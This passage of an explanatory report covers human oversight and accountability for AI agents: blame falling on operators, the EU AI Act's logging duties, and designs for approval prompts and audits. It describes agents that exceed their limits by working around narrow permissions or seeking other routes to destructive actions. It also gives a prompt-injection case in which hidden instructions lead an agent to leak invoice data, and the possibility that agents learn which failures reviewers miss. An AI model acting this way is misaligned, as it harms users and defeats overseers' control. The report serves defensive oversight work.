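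People who sue over an agent's mistake usually want compensation, and employers generally have to pay for harm that their staff cause at work, so these claims tend to reach a company. IT Brew's *Who’s accountable when there’s an AI disaster?* (2025) gives the example of Air Canada, which had to compensate a traveller in 2024 for wrong information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. No employee had checked the chatbot's answer, so Air Canada had no member of staff to blame either.

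Prosecutors usually have to show that a particular person was at fault, and employers can often discipline anyone they think was at fault. An approval under somebody's name gives both convenient evidence. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that having to pay for harm gives companies a direct financial reason to find risks before they release a system. This incentive works only if the penalty falls on whoever could have reduced the risk. A programmer who loses his job for approving the branch deletion can't redesign the prompt or change the rules on the shared server.

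### Blame for the nearest operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can be held morally and legally responsible despite having had limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

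One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency cooling pumps, and newspapers soon blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filter that clogged that morning.

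The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so only the pilots can be blamed if the handover itself confuses them.

Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes in both cases, but she objects that many accounts of the accidents went no further. She describes the Therac-25 as an exception. This radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its technicians couldn't have known that it was malfunctioning, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the press began covering the story. Elish studied public perceptions, mainly American ones, so her cases show how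 an operator can come to be blamed but not how often this happens.

Action logs could make this more likely, because they record the last human decision better than earlier ones. In the branch case, the log shows a user's name, a time and the words "approved at a prompt". It has no field for the manager's decision to allow agents on the shared server, or for the vendor's decision to display a pattern instead of the branches it matched, so an investigator who reads only the log will find only the user in it.

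Some workers have to answer for decisions they never made. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes interviews by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. In some of their jobs, an AI system approved or refused a loan and the worker had to explain the result to the customer. The researchers call these workers "explainers-of-record". One said the system "kind of leaves us in the dark". The workers wanted a way to report circumstances the system couldn't detect, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency. The researchers picked contrasting cases and interviewed only workers, so they can't say how common this arrangement is.

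### Oversight as permission to use a flawed system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), the legal scholar Ben Green blames the rules themselves. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government use of algorithms, including algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Some of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others require that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human review.

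According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably do the checking that oversight policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies therefore let governments adopt faulty or controversial algorithms on the basis of a safeguard that doesn't work, and let vendors and agencies shift blame to junior staff when something goes wrong.

Green would make an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights or can't be trusted, he thinks no human check should make it acceptable.

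The second step depends on the first, because confidence in the arrangement would be justified if reviewers caught nearly every error. For permission prompts, good evidence supports the first step. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. When Yan's participants could read overreach in plain language, they blocked about 60% of it, which is much better but still lets about 40% through.

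Weak oversight is better than none if everything else stays the same, but an organisation that relies on it may drop another safeguard or use a riskier system than it otherwise would.

### Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency.

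One camera in the car faced the road and another faced Vasquez, while the car's computer stored what its sensors detected. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used these records to reconstruct the crash. The sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly changed how it classified her. Just over a second before the impact, the software determined that the car needed to brake hard.

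The car didn't brake, because Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour. Uber relied on the driver to intervene, but the system had no way of alerting her. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Elish cites the expectation that it would have stopped the car in time.

The second camera showed Vasquez looking down until about a second before the impact. At first it was unclear whether she had been looking at the car's monitoring screen or at her own phone. Streaming service records showed that a television programme had been playing, and the NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her.

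Television stations replayed the footage, and within days Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out seeking charges against the driver.

| Party | What it controlled | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Steering and brakes, if she was watching the road | Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation |
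| Uber | Software, emergency braking, staffing and training | A prosecutor found no basis for criminal liability in 2019. Uber settled with relatives of the victim |
| Uber's engineers and managers | The decisions behind all of these | No criminal charges |
| State of Arizona | Permission to test on public roads | It suspended Uber's tests, and the NTSB criticised its oversight |

In its final report of November 2019, the NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the fatal crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency among the contributing factors. Uber had also reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. It had recordings of its drivers' behaviour that would have revealed inattention, but the NTSB found that it rarely checked them before the crash.

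Prosecutors charged Vasquez after Elish wrote, and the case only partly fits her concept. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, so Vasquez had more control than a pure scapegoat would. But she was the only person to face a criminal penalty, even though Uber's decisions had made her lapse far more dangerous. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her share of the blame against the company's.

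Green's argument fits better, although Uber was a private company and the driver wasn't reviewing an official decision. Uber used her presence to justify leaving out the automatic braking, so the human check replaced a safeguard that might have worked. Uber also gave her a long, monotonous monitoring task, which people have done badly in experiments since Mackworth's.

### What the EU AI Act requires

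Green quotes the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which called human oversight "strictly necessary" to reduce the risks of AI. The EU adopted the Act in 2024. It specifies what human oversight involves for systems it classes as high-risk, and divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For most of these systems, the Act doesn't specify the exact fields to log, so a provider must work out whether it needs to record the full arguments of every tool call.

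Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, because an overseer who knows about the bias may still see the system's answer before forming their own.

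For systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces, Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 12 requires the log to identify those two people, but not to record how long they spent on the match or how many others they checked that day.

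Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Other laws can require a longer period. If someone discovers harm after six months, the log may no longer exist.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This duty addresses Elish's concern more directly than the others do, because it makes the organisation responsible for choosing someone who can intervene.

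| Duty | Who bears it | Does it require anyone to read the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic recording (Article 12) | Provider | No |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | No, since overseers may watch the system directly |
| Keeping logs (Article 19) | Provider | No |
| Competent overseers with authority (Article 26) | Deployer | No |
| Monitoring the system's operation (Article 26) | Deployer | Only if the provider's instructions call for it |
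| Keeping logs (Article 26) | Deployer | No |

The monitoring duty comes closest to requiring someone to read the logs. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, which must explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. Deployers would therefore have to read part of the log if the instructions required a weekly review of all blocked actions, but not if they only gave the file's location. Providers must also analyse how their systems perform after sale, which may involve logs, and authorities can demand logs during an investigation. The Act makes it likely that a record will exist when someone asks for it, but largely leaves companies to decide whether to read it routinely.

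These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July delayed them. The duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. AIhub, a website about AI research, calls the delay part of a regulatory retreat at a time when companies are deploying agents faster.

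Even after 2027, most coding agents and personal assistants will fall outside the high-risk class, which includes uses such as hiring and managing workers, scoring borrowers, grading students, deciding on public benefits and running critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that deletes git branches or books a trip normally isn't. Some agents used in the listed areas are also exempt because they do only narrow or preparatory tasks and don't profile people.

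The same general-purpose assistant can be classified differently depending on how it is used. A company that uses one to rank applicants may take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. The Act also largely excludes testing before a product's release, so these four articles probably wouldn't have covered the tests behind the incidents of July 2026.

### What outside auditors examine

Laws that require outside audits usually don't require anyone to review an agent's action log. From 2028, Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, but these audits cover the developer's own safety practices. An auditor checking how a developer manages dangerous capabilities would have no reason to open the log of a customer whose agent deleted some branches.

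New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favours candidates of different sexes and ethnic groups. This can reveal a pattern that someone reviewing single decisions would miss, but it doesn't test whether the recruiter who is meant to check the tool's output ever disagrees with it.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. The auditors check whether the company has met its legal duties, so they examine procedures and test samples of evidence. This kind of audit is the closest to what agent oversight needs. Auditors could establish, for instance, whether staff respond to alerts within the time the company has promised.

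How much an audit finds depends on its scope and on who supplies the records. METR and Redwood Research couldn't report why OpenAI's staff let the test continue, because the company's safeguards were outside the agreed scope. An annual audit with the same limits would not cover how people oversee the agents.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both companies' incidents, the party that caused the harm held the main record and reviewed it only after an outside event. It calls keeping logs "a precondition, not control", and logs no one queries "archaeology". It advises companies to check whether their contracts require vendors to notify them when an incident in the vendor's systems affects theirs. For a company that can't audit its vendor, such a clause may be more useful than an annual certificate.

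### Amazon and IBM on who owns the result

Some technology companies no longer defend having a person approve each step an agent takes. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, says people asked to approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*).

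Amazon's alternative, which Brandwine calls "accountability end to end", keeps a person's identity and ownership attached to the whole workflow, even though that person doesn't approve every step. If an agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, whoever deployed the agent is responsible. Amazon's logs name both the agent and the person it acted for. Brandwine wants this accountability to make people think about how they deploy agents without becoming afraid to use them.

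Amazon also prohibits some destructive actions, sets a maximum level of access for each agent and narrows that access to suit the task. These limits matter for fairness to owners as well as for safety. Brandwine describes agents that fix on a destructive method, such as deleting a database to upgrade it, and look for another route when they lack permission. An owner can reasonably answer for the access they gave such an agent, but could hardly have predicted every route it would try.

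"Deploy" also has different meanings in Amazon's rule and the AI Act. Under the Act, the deployer of an agent at work is normally the company, but in Brandwine's example it is one employee. The company therefore answers to a regulator under the Act, whereas the employee answers to the company under Amazon's rule.

Amazon has faced criticism over how it treats the person who answers for an agent's actions. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes an incident that Amazon traced to an engineer who had acted on an agent's inaccurate advice. Amazon then added reviews by senior engineers. When Amazon publicly disputed a press report about its coding agent Kiro, the newsletter Last Week in AWS accused it of working harder to defend AI's reputation than its engineers'. That is one commentator's opinion, but it closely matches Elish's description of a technology that avoids blame while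 its operator takes it.

According to The Next Web, IBM wants people to be accountable at every stage of AI development and warns that relying on humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering". The company that built or chose the system puts a person at the end of the process, and liability for the system's decisions shifts to that person.

In IBM's *The ethicist’s rule*, Francesca Rossi, the company's head of responsible AI, says that the "only accountable entity is the human being". She is talking mainly about her own use of chatbots, in which she opens every reference to check that the paper exists. Her rule is fair when the user can check the output before relying on it. But it could produce the laundering that IBM warns about if it is applied to an agent that has already deleted something.

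*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a post on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, accuses governance software of enabling liability laundering. It argues that when people can't keep up with unstable AI systems, vendors sell automated oversight built on the same kind of models, and companies present its clean compliance reports as proof of responsible use. The argument is too sweeping, since auto mode measurably stopped more dangerous commands than people did. But companies can shift blame with a clean report as effectively as with a signature.

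### Owners who can't inspect what they own

Amazon's rule and IBM's warning are both based on the assumption that a named person can find out what the system did and change it. Critics reply that if the person can't do this, they are responsible in name only, like someone who approves a request without reading it.

According to SmarterArticles, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked 29 experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail, and 72 percent agreed that it will. One of them, the software executive Amit Shah, said that calling agents autonomous enables "blame laundering with better vocabulary". The organisers then recommended naming a human accountable for every decision and governing the whole system, including its developers. SmarterArticles observes that organisations will find it much easier to name a person than to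 govern the whole system.

The person held responsible for an AI system's action often lacks the evidence to explain it. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, by Piernot and Ana Jankov, explains that companies often log the inputs and outputs of an AI service, but not the model version, retrieved documents or settings behind a particular result. Several suppliers may each hold part of the evidence. A company can therefore have a clear legal duty to explain why it refused a loan but be unable to reconstruct the decision.

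In IBM's (2026) survey of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. IBM sells software for controlling AI, so it had a reason to publicise that answer. But if executives with budgets and staff report this, an engineer with one agent and a deadline is unlikely to have more control.

Owners also need to be free to use their authority. Dan Leiva, an adviser quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, says that a reviewer must be able to stop the system without penalty, because otherwise nobody will stop it. Some governments have begun to protect reviewers' authority in law. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) reports that Malaysia has proposed a right to review by someone with the authority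 and competence to overrule the machine. Vietnam has banned obstructing or disabling human oversight since March 2026. The Forum infers that letting reviewers' judgment weaken through over-reliance might also break Vietnam's law, but this is only its own reading.

People harmed by an agent have even less access to the evidence than its owner. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but the Commission withdrew it. A revised directive on defective products, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and allows similar orders. Individuals can claim compensation under it for injury, damaged property and lost personal data files, but not for data used for professional purposes, so the team that lost its branches couldn't use it.

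*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, who designed the system or decided how to use it. Those outside hold more of the evidence and can change more of the causes. The proposal wouldn't excuse a reviewer who ignored an obvious danger, as some do, including in Vasquez's case. In the branch case, though, the first questions would go to the vendor that designed the prompt and the manager who let an agent carry out a vague request on a shared server.

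## Design choices that keep human review effective

The manager who sets an agent's permissions and the vendor that designs its prompts decide how much a reviewer has to check, what the reviewer sees and whether anyone tests the reviewer. Researchers have tried some of these design choices with agents. Others have been tried in hospitals or psychology experiments and may not work with agents, and several are only proposals.

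| Choice | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes, narrow permissions and fixed gates | Too many actions to review | Tested with agents | Agents can do less |
| Undo | Review that comes too late | Proposed | Storage, and some actions have no undo |
| People only for high-impact actions | Approval fatigue | Borrowed from hospital drug alerts | Wrongly ranked actions run unseen |
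| Prompts that state consequences | Commands that reviewers can't interpret | Tested with agents | Slower, more tiring reviews |
| Approval of plans | Prompts without context | Usage data, but no test of harm caught | Agents may depart from the plan |
| Required reasons | Approval without thought | Borrowed from hospitals, and weak | Stock answers |
| Forced thinking before advice | Automation bias | Borrowed from experiments on AI advice | Users like the system less |
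| Seeded tests | Unknown miss rate | Tried with agents and in radiology | Preparation, and surveillance of staff |
| Scheduled log reading and automatic pauses | Unread logs and unanswered alerts | Proposed, with support from the 2026 incidents | Readers' time and interrupted work |
| Rotation and practice without AI | Fading attention and skill | Breaks borrowed from vigilance research, the rest proposed | Slower work |

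### Giving reviewers less to check

In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no human approval. A sandbox also limits the damage when other checks fail, as Anthropic noted in March 2026 when NIST asked for advice on securing agents. An agent misled by hidden instructions does little harm if it can reach only a scratch folder, but it can do serious harm if it can also read stored passwords and the whole disk.

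Permissions can also be narrow within a tool. An agent can be given access to only part of a user's email, or allowed to pay invoices only to known recipients. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts on Anthropic's product site, engineers at Nuro ban the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it.

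Agents can get around narrow permissions without breaking them. Anthropic describes an agent that has no access to email but passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. Another can't open the personnel system but works out salaries from budgets and offer letters. Permissions also tend to grow. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 16 of 21 agent systems let users configure an agent's scope, and that users widen this scope over time but don't narrow it. A firm could make extra access expire when the task ends, though users would then have to grant it more often.

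*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate against a subtler problem. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then ask to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name looks ordinary, so the problem is visible only in the file's history.

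The researchers built a monitor that tracks which files an agent made from which others, and checks each consequential action against the user's original restriction. They ran two small open models 120 times each on tasks with hostile content. Without the monitor, one agent did something forbidden in 52 runs and the other in 58. With it, those counts fell to 6 and 7, but each agent also finished four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. In a separate test, the monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its record of those steps.

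The gate needs complete records. When the researchers withheld some, it blocked whatever it couldn't trace, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 77%. The attacks came from only 24 templates, which the researchers wrote themselves and repeated five times, so the counts are weaker evidence than they appear.

If an agent's actions can be undone, a reviewer who catches a mistake late can still limit the harm. The branch deletion would have done little harm if the server had kept deleted branches for 30 days. Google Cloud has suggested grouping an agent's actions into chunks that a user can reverse together. Rollback was among organisations' most common requests to NIST, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

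The argument for undo rests more on common sense than on experiments with agents. Undo takes storage, keeps copies of data that somebody may have wanted deleted, and can't make a leaked password secret again. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems show more clearly which actions can be reversed. Users could then save their attention for the actions that can't.

### Reserving people for the actions that matter most

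Researchers, companies and government institutes from 13 countries published recommendations on managing agents in July 2026, after a meeting in Singapore in May. They consider it impossible for people to approve every action in a long chain. They recommend requiring human decisions at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and requiring fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. Singapore's framework for agents lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user.

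Companies told NIST much the same in March. Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, and gave the AI approvals in its Copilot Studio as an example. Microsoft says a model there approves or rejects requests such as invoices under the customer's business rules, while people can oversee the process and make the critical decisions. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both warned about approval fatigue. Anthropic wants oversight to move towards reviewing plans, answering the agent's questions and checking irreversible actions, but would keep approval of single actions where it still helps.

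Many organisations agree partly because they face the same problem, but companies that sell agents also benefit when customers see fewer prompts. Neither the recommendations nor the submissions include tests of whether reviewers catch more harm this way, and filtering the requests didn't help reviewers in Yan's experiment. Relaxing approval for a reliable agent has another drawback, because a good record on routine tasks is weak evidence of how the agent will handle an unfamiliar one.

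Some firms already divide the work this way. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who configured auto mode so that it doesn't approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each call himself when he works on production infrastructure. These accounts show the arrangement is practical, but they don't measure how many mistakes it prevents.

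Somebody also has to decide which actions count as high-impact. As Anthropic points out, this often depends on circumstances the agent can't see. For example, a branch may be the only copy of six months' work or an experiment that everyone has forgotten. The agent can sometimes find out by asking. Anthropic reports that Claude asks for clarification in 16.4% of its turns on the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate on the simplest, but concedes that Claude may not always stop at the right moments.

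### What happened when hospitals ranked their drug alerts

Hospitals have tried ranking warnings for much longer. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a 2009 study by Paterno and colleagues that compared two hospitals whose prescribing software warned of drug interactions. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital that sorted warnings by severity, and 34% at the one that didn't.

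The difference is so large that ranking probably helped, but two hospitals can differ in many other ways. A rate of exactly 100% also suggests that the software may not have let clinicians override those warnings. If so, the figure reflects the effect of blocking and isn't evidence that ranking improves people's judgment.

Labelling an alert "severe" doesn't guarantee that people will pay attention to it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital had classed as very severe between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. One pair of blood-thinning treatments caused about half of the alerts, and the software often failed to account for facts about the patient that would have ruled out the danger. Fixing the rule for that pair could have done more to keep doctors' attention than adding another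 colour or level of warning.

A later trial took this approach in intensive care, where doctors override about 90% of interaction alerts, mostly with good reason. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that the hospitals kept only the alerts that mattered in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, staff gave 12–14% fewer high-risk drug combinations. Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff monitored more of the remaining combinations properly.

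*The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) appears to be the plan for this trial. Groups of units switch to the new alerts at different times, in random order, which makes the result more trustworthy than a comparison of two hospitals. The trial also measured what patients received rather than which button doctors pressed. Its 12–14% is probably a better guide to what a firm can gain by pruning prompts than the jump from 34% to 100%.

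Ranking requires ongoing expert work. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus on how many levels there should be or what to call them. Drug database vendors rank interactions for a generic patient because they don't know the real one. An agent's vendor similarly doesn't know the customer's branches and databases, so the customer has to do part of the ranking.

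### Prompts that explain the consequences

When an action reaches a person, the prompt should help them judge it. Zhong and colleagues found reports of file damage in which users had approved commands without being able to tell what the commands would do. Hossain and colleagues tested a remedy with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four prompts. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe.

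| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

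In the invoice case, the last prompt quoted the user's restriction and stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. It linked this statement to the supporting log entries but did not label the action a violation, so participants still had to decide whether it was one.

Between the shortest prompt and the last one, participants became better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones (sensitivity rose from about 1.3 to 1.8) and readier to refuse (criterion fell from about 0.8 to 0.2).

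Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from showing people the facts. Unsafe approvals were about another 8 percentage points lower when the same facts were organised around the consequence, but the margin of error runs from 20 points fewer to 4 points more, so this may have made no difference. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether or not the prompt was organised this way.

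The fuller prompts doubled the time per decision, and participants rated them more demanding (about 43 on a 100-point workload scale, against 27 for the short description). People may stop reading such prompts if they see fifty a day. The participants also knew that their job was to review, and half of the requests they saw should have been refused. Reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request would probably miss more of them.

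A summary can also mislead. If it wrongly states that a file contains only totals, a reviewer who trusts it may do worse than one who has to open the file. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing this with deliberately wrong summaries. For the branch deletion, a good prompt would quote "clean up old branches", list the matching branches with the date each was last changed, and state that the command deletes them for the whole team.

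### Approving plans and forcing thought

Asking users to approve a plan instead of each action may get more of their attention, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent can read the code and ask questions but can't change files until the user approves a plan, so the user has to understand one proposal instead of many separate commands.

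Plan review works only if the plan is short enough to read, as Anthropic admits, and the agent then follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed an agent would follow its plan. But an agent could list a sensible step, such as "Remove stale branches", and still run the wrong command. A firm therefore needs another check when the agent does something irreversible, even under an approved plan.

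Checkpoints during the task are a compromise. According to Salerno and colleagues, a study by Zhou and others found that 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's progress at intermediate points rather than only at the end. People are more likely to use a check they like, though they won't necessarily catch more errors with it.

Some systems prompt people to give a reason for their decision. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. The most common reason, given for a third of the overrides, was "Will Monitor as Recommended". For another 27%, doctors said they would adjust the dose.

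Judging by these reasons, many doctors who overrode an alert may still have acted on it. But a stock phrase is easy to select without thinking, and only a later check can show whether anyone monitored the patient. A specific question might work better. For example, before approving a deletion, a reviewer could be required to name the branch that would be hardest to restore, which they can't do without looking at the list. Routine commands should not require this kind of question.

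Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing, which makes people think analytically before they accept a computer's advice, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In examples given by Mitchell and colleagues, people record their own judgment before they see the system's, or choose whether and when to see its answer. In the experiment, cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance on the AI compared with simply explaining its recommendations.

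Participants performed better when the design did more to make them think, but they trusted and liked the system less. A vendor that chooses prompts by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to discard the ones that work. The benefits were also larger for people who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, so these prompts may help a firm's most careful reviewers most.

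The experiment didn't involve approving agents' actions. Before seeing an agent's command, a reviewer could read the task and say what the agent should be allowed to delete. This would be tedious for every file edit but reasonable for commands that affect a production database.

### Measuring the reviewers

A firm can use a seeded test to measure how often its own reviewers miss harm, which it can't learn from these changes or from an approval rate. Evans and colleagues ran such a test with radiologists, and Anthropic's study of coding testers used much the same method.

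Airports use the same method. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. The test becomes less reliable if screeners learn to recognise the artificial pictures. Seeded commands would have the same weakness if they all came from one short list.

Seeding might also make people more alert. Bursts of frequent targets helped in the laboratory, but the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study still missed many cancers despite the seeded cases. A few tests a week are therefore more useful for measuring how often reviewers miss problems than for making them more alert.

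Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss a test a break, a change of task or retraining. They also propose watching between tests for signs of fading attention, such as reviews getting faster while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise.

Review times need careful interpretation. Half a second is too short to read a command, but participants in Hossain and colleagues' study spent longer on the chronological log than on the organised version and approved more unsafe requests when using it. If managers reward slow reviews, people can leave the prompt open while they do something else. Mitchell and colleagues warn about this kind of gaming, and about employers who collect such data to improve oversight and then use them to judge staff. Reporting results only for the whole team would reduce the second risk, though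 it could hide that one person needs help.

### Making sure that somebody reads the log

Logs go unread when no one is assigned to read them. A firm can assign someone to read a random sample and search the logs for specific patterns, such as borrowed access tokens, deletions outside the project folder and attempts to switch off monitoring. The random sample can turn up problems no one had thought of, while a search can find one instance of a known problem among millions of entries. Anthropic's search of its stored test runs in July 2026 is the best argument for searching for specific patterns, because it succeeded once staff knew what to look for.

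Reviewers shouldn't belong to the team whose agents they check. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating anyone who oversees an agent from anyone who benefits when its work goes through. At the teaching hospital with the 38,409 alerts, pharmacists filled this independent role by reviewing some of the doctors' overrides. They recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. That is about 40 reviews for each accepted change, which may be worthwhile for dangerous drugs but not for every file edit.

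Reviewers also need the authority to pause an agent. At OpenAI in June 2026, staff investigated a correct alert and let the test continue. A rule that lets the person on duty pause any run, and requires a manager to justify restarting it, would make caution the easier choice. If nobody answers an alert within a set time, software can pause the agent automatically. The pause control has to run outside the agent's program so that the agent can't disable it.

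OpenAI's new 30-minute rule is close to this. If false alerts keep stopping useful work, someone will be tempted to raise the threshold until alerts almost never fire. Reporting the number of false pauses and missed incidents together would at least make that trade-off visible.

### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues think better prompts and logs aren't enough, because oversight "degrades the overseer". They suggest that another mechanism, besides the loss of skill and awareness Bainbridge described, could make the problem worse.

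Developers often train and evaluate models with signals from users, such as approvals. If a tired reviewer approves a fluent explanation without checking it, and the developer counts this approval as success, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. These summaries make the next reviewer less careful. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to overlook. The researchers present this loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened in a deployed agent. Developers could guard against it by checking some approvals independently before using them for training.

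Proposed remedies combine design with changes to people's jobs. Enforced breaks and shared shifts protect attention. Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. Regular practice without AI preserves the skill needed to judge an agent's work. Employers should also drop output targets that penalize careful review. Vigilance experiments support breaks well, but the effect of unassisted practice on people who oversee agents remains untested. Such practice also takes time, since a programmer will sometimes spend a morning on work that an agent could finish in minutes.

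Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan unfolds. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. People can also adapt by approving more of what agents do. Among reviewers of agents' code whose habits clearly changed, about a third approved less over time, but two-thirds approved more.

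Others expect better tools and fuller explanations to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that no interface eliminates the fatigue of a long session. Hossain and colleagues' results support both sides. Better information more than halved unsafe approvals, yet people with the best prompt still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

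Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting better training to make human oversight unnecessary, because that assumes progress nobody has demonstrated, while laws and safety policies require oversight now. Training on users' preferences may even reward agreeable answers that make people less vigilant. Safer agents would reduce harm, but people would probably miss a larger share of the remaining harmful actions because those actions would be rarer.

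### A design for a firm with 50 agents

Suppose a firm runs 50 agents that each make 20 calls an hour, or 8,000 calls in total over an eight-hour day, spread across 100 sessions. The firm gives every agent a sandbox and blocks a few actions outright, including switching off the log, sending credentials outside the firm and recursive deletes outside the project folder. Its git server archives deleted branches for 30 days, so a mistaken deletion can be undone within that time.

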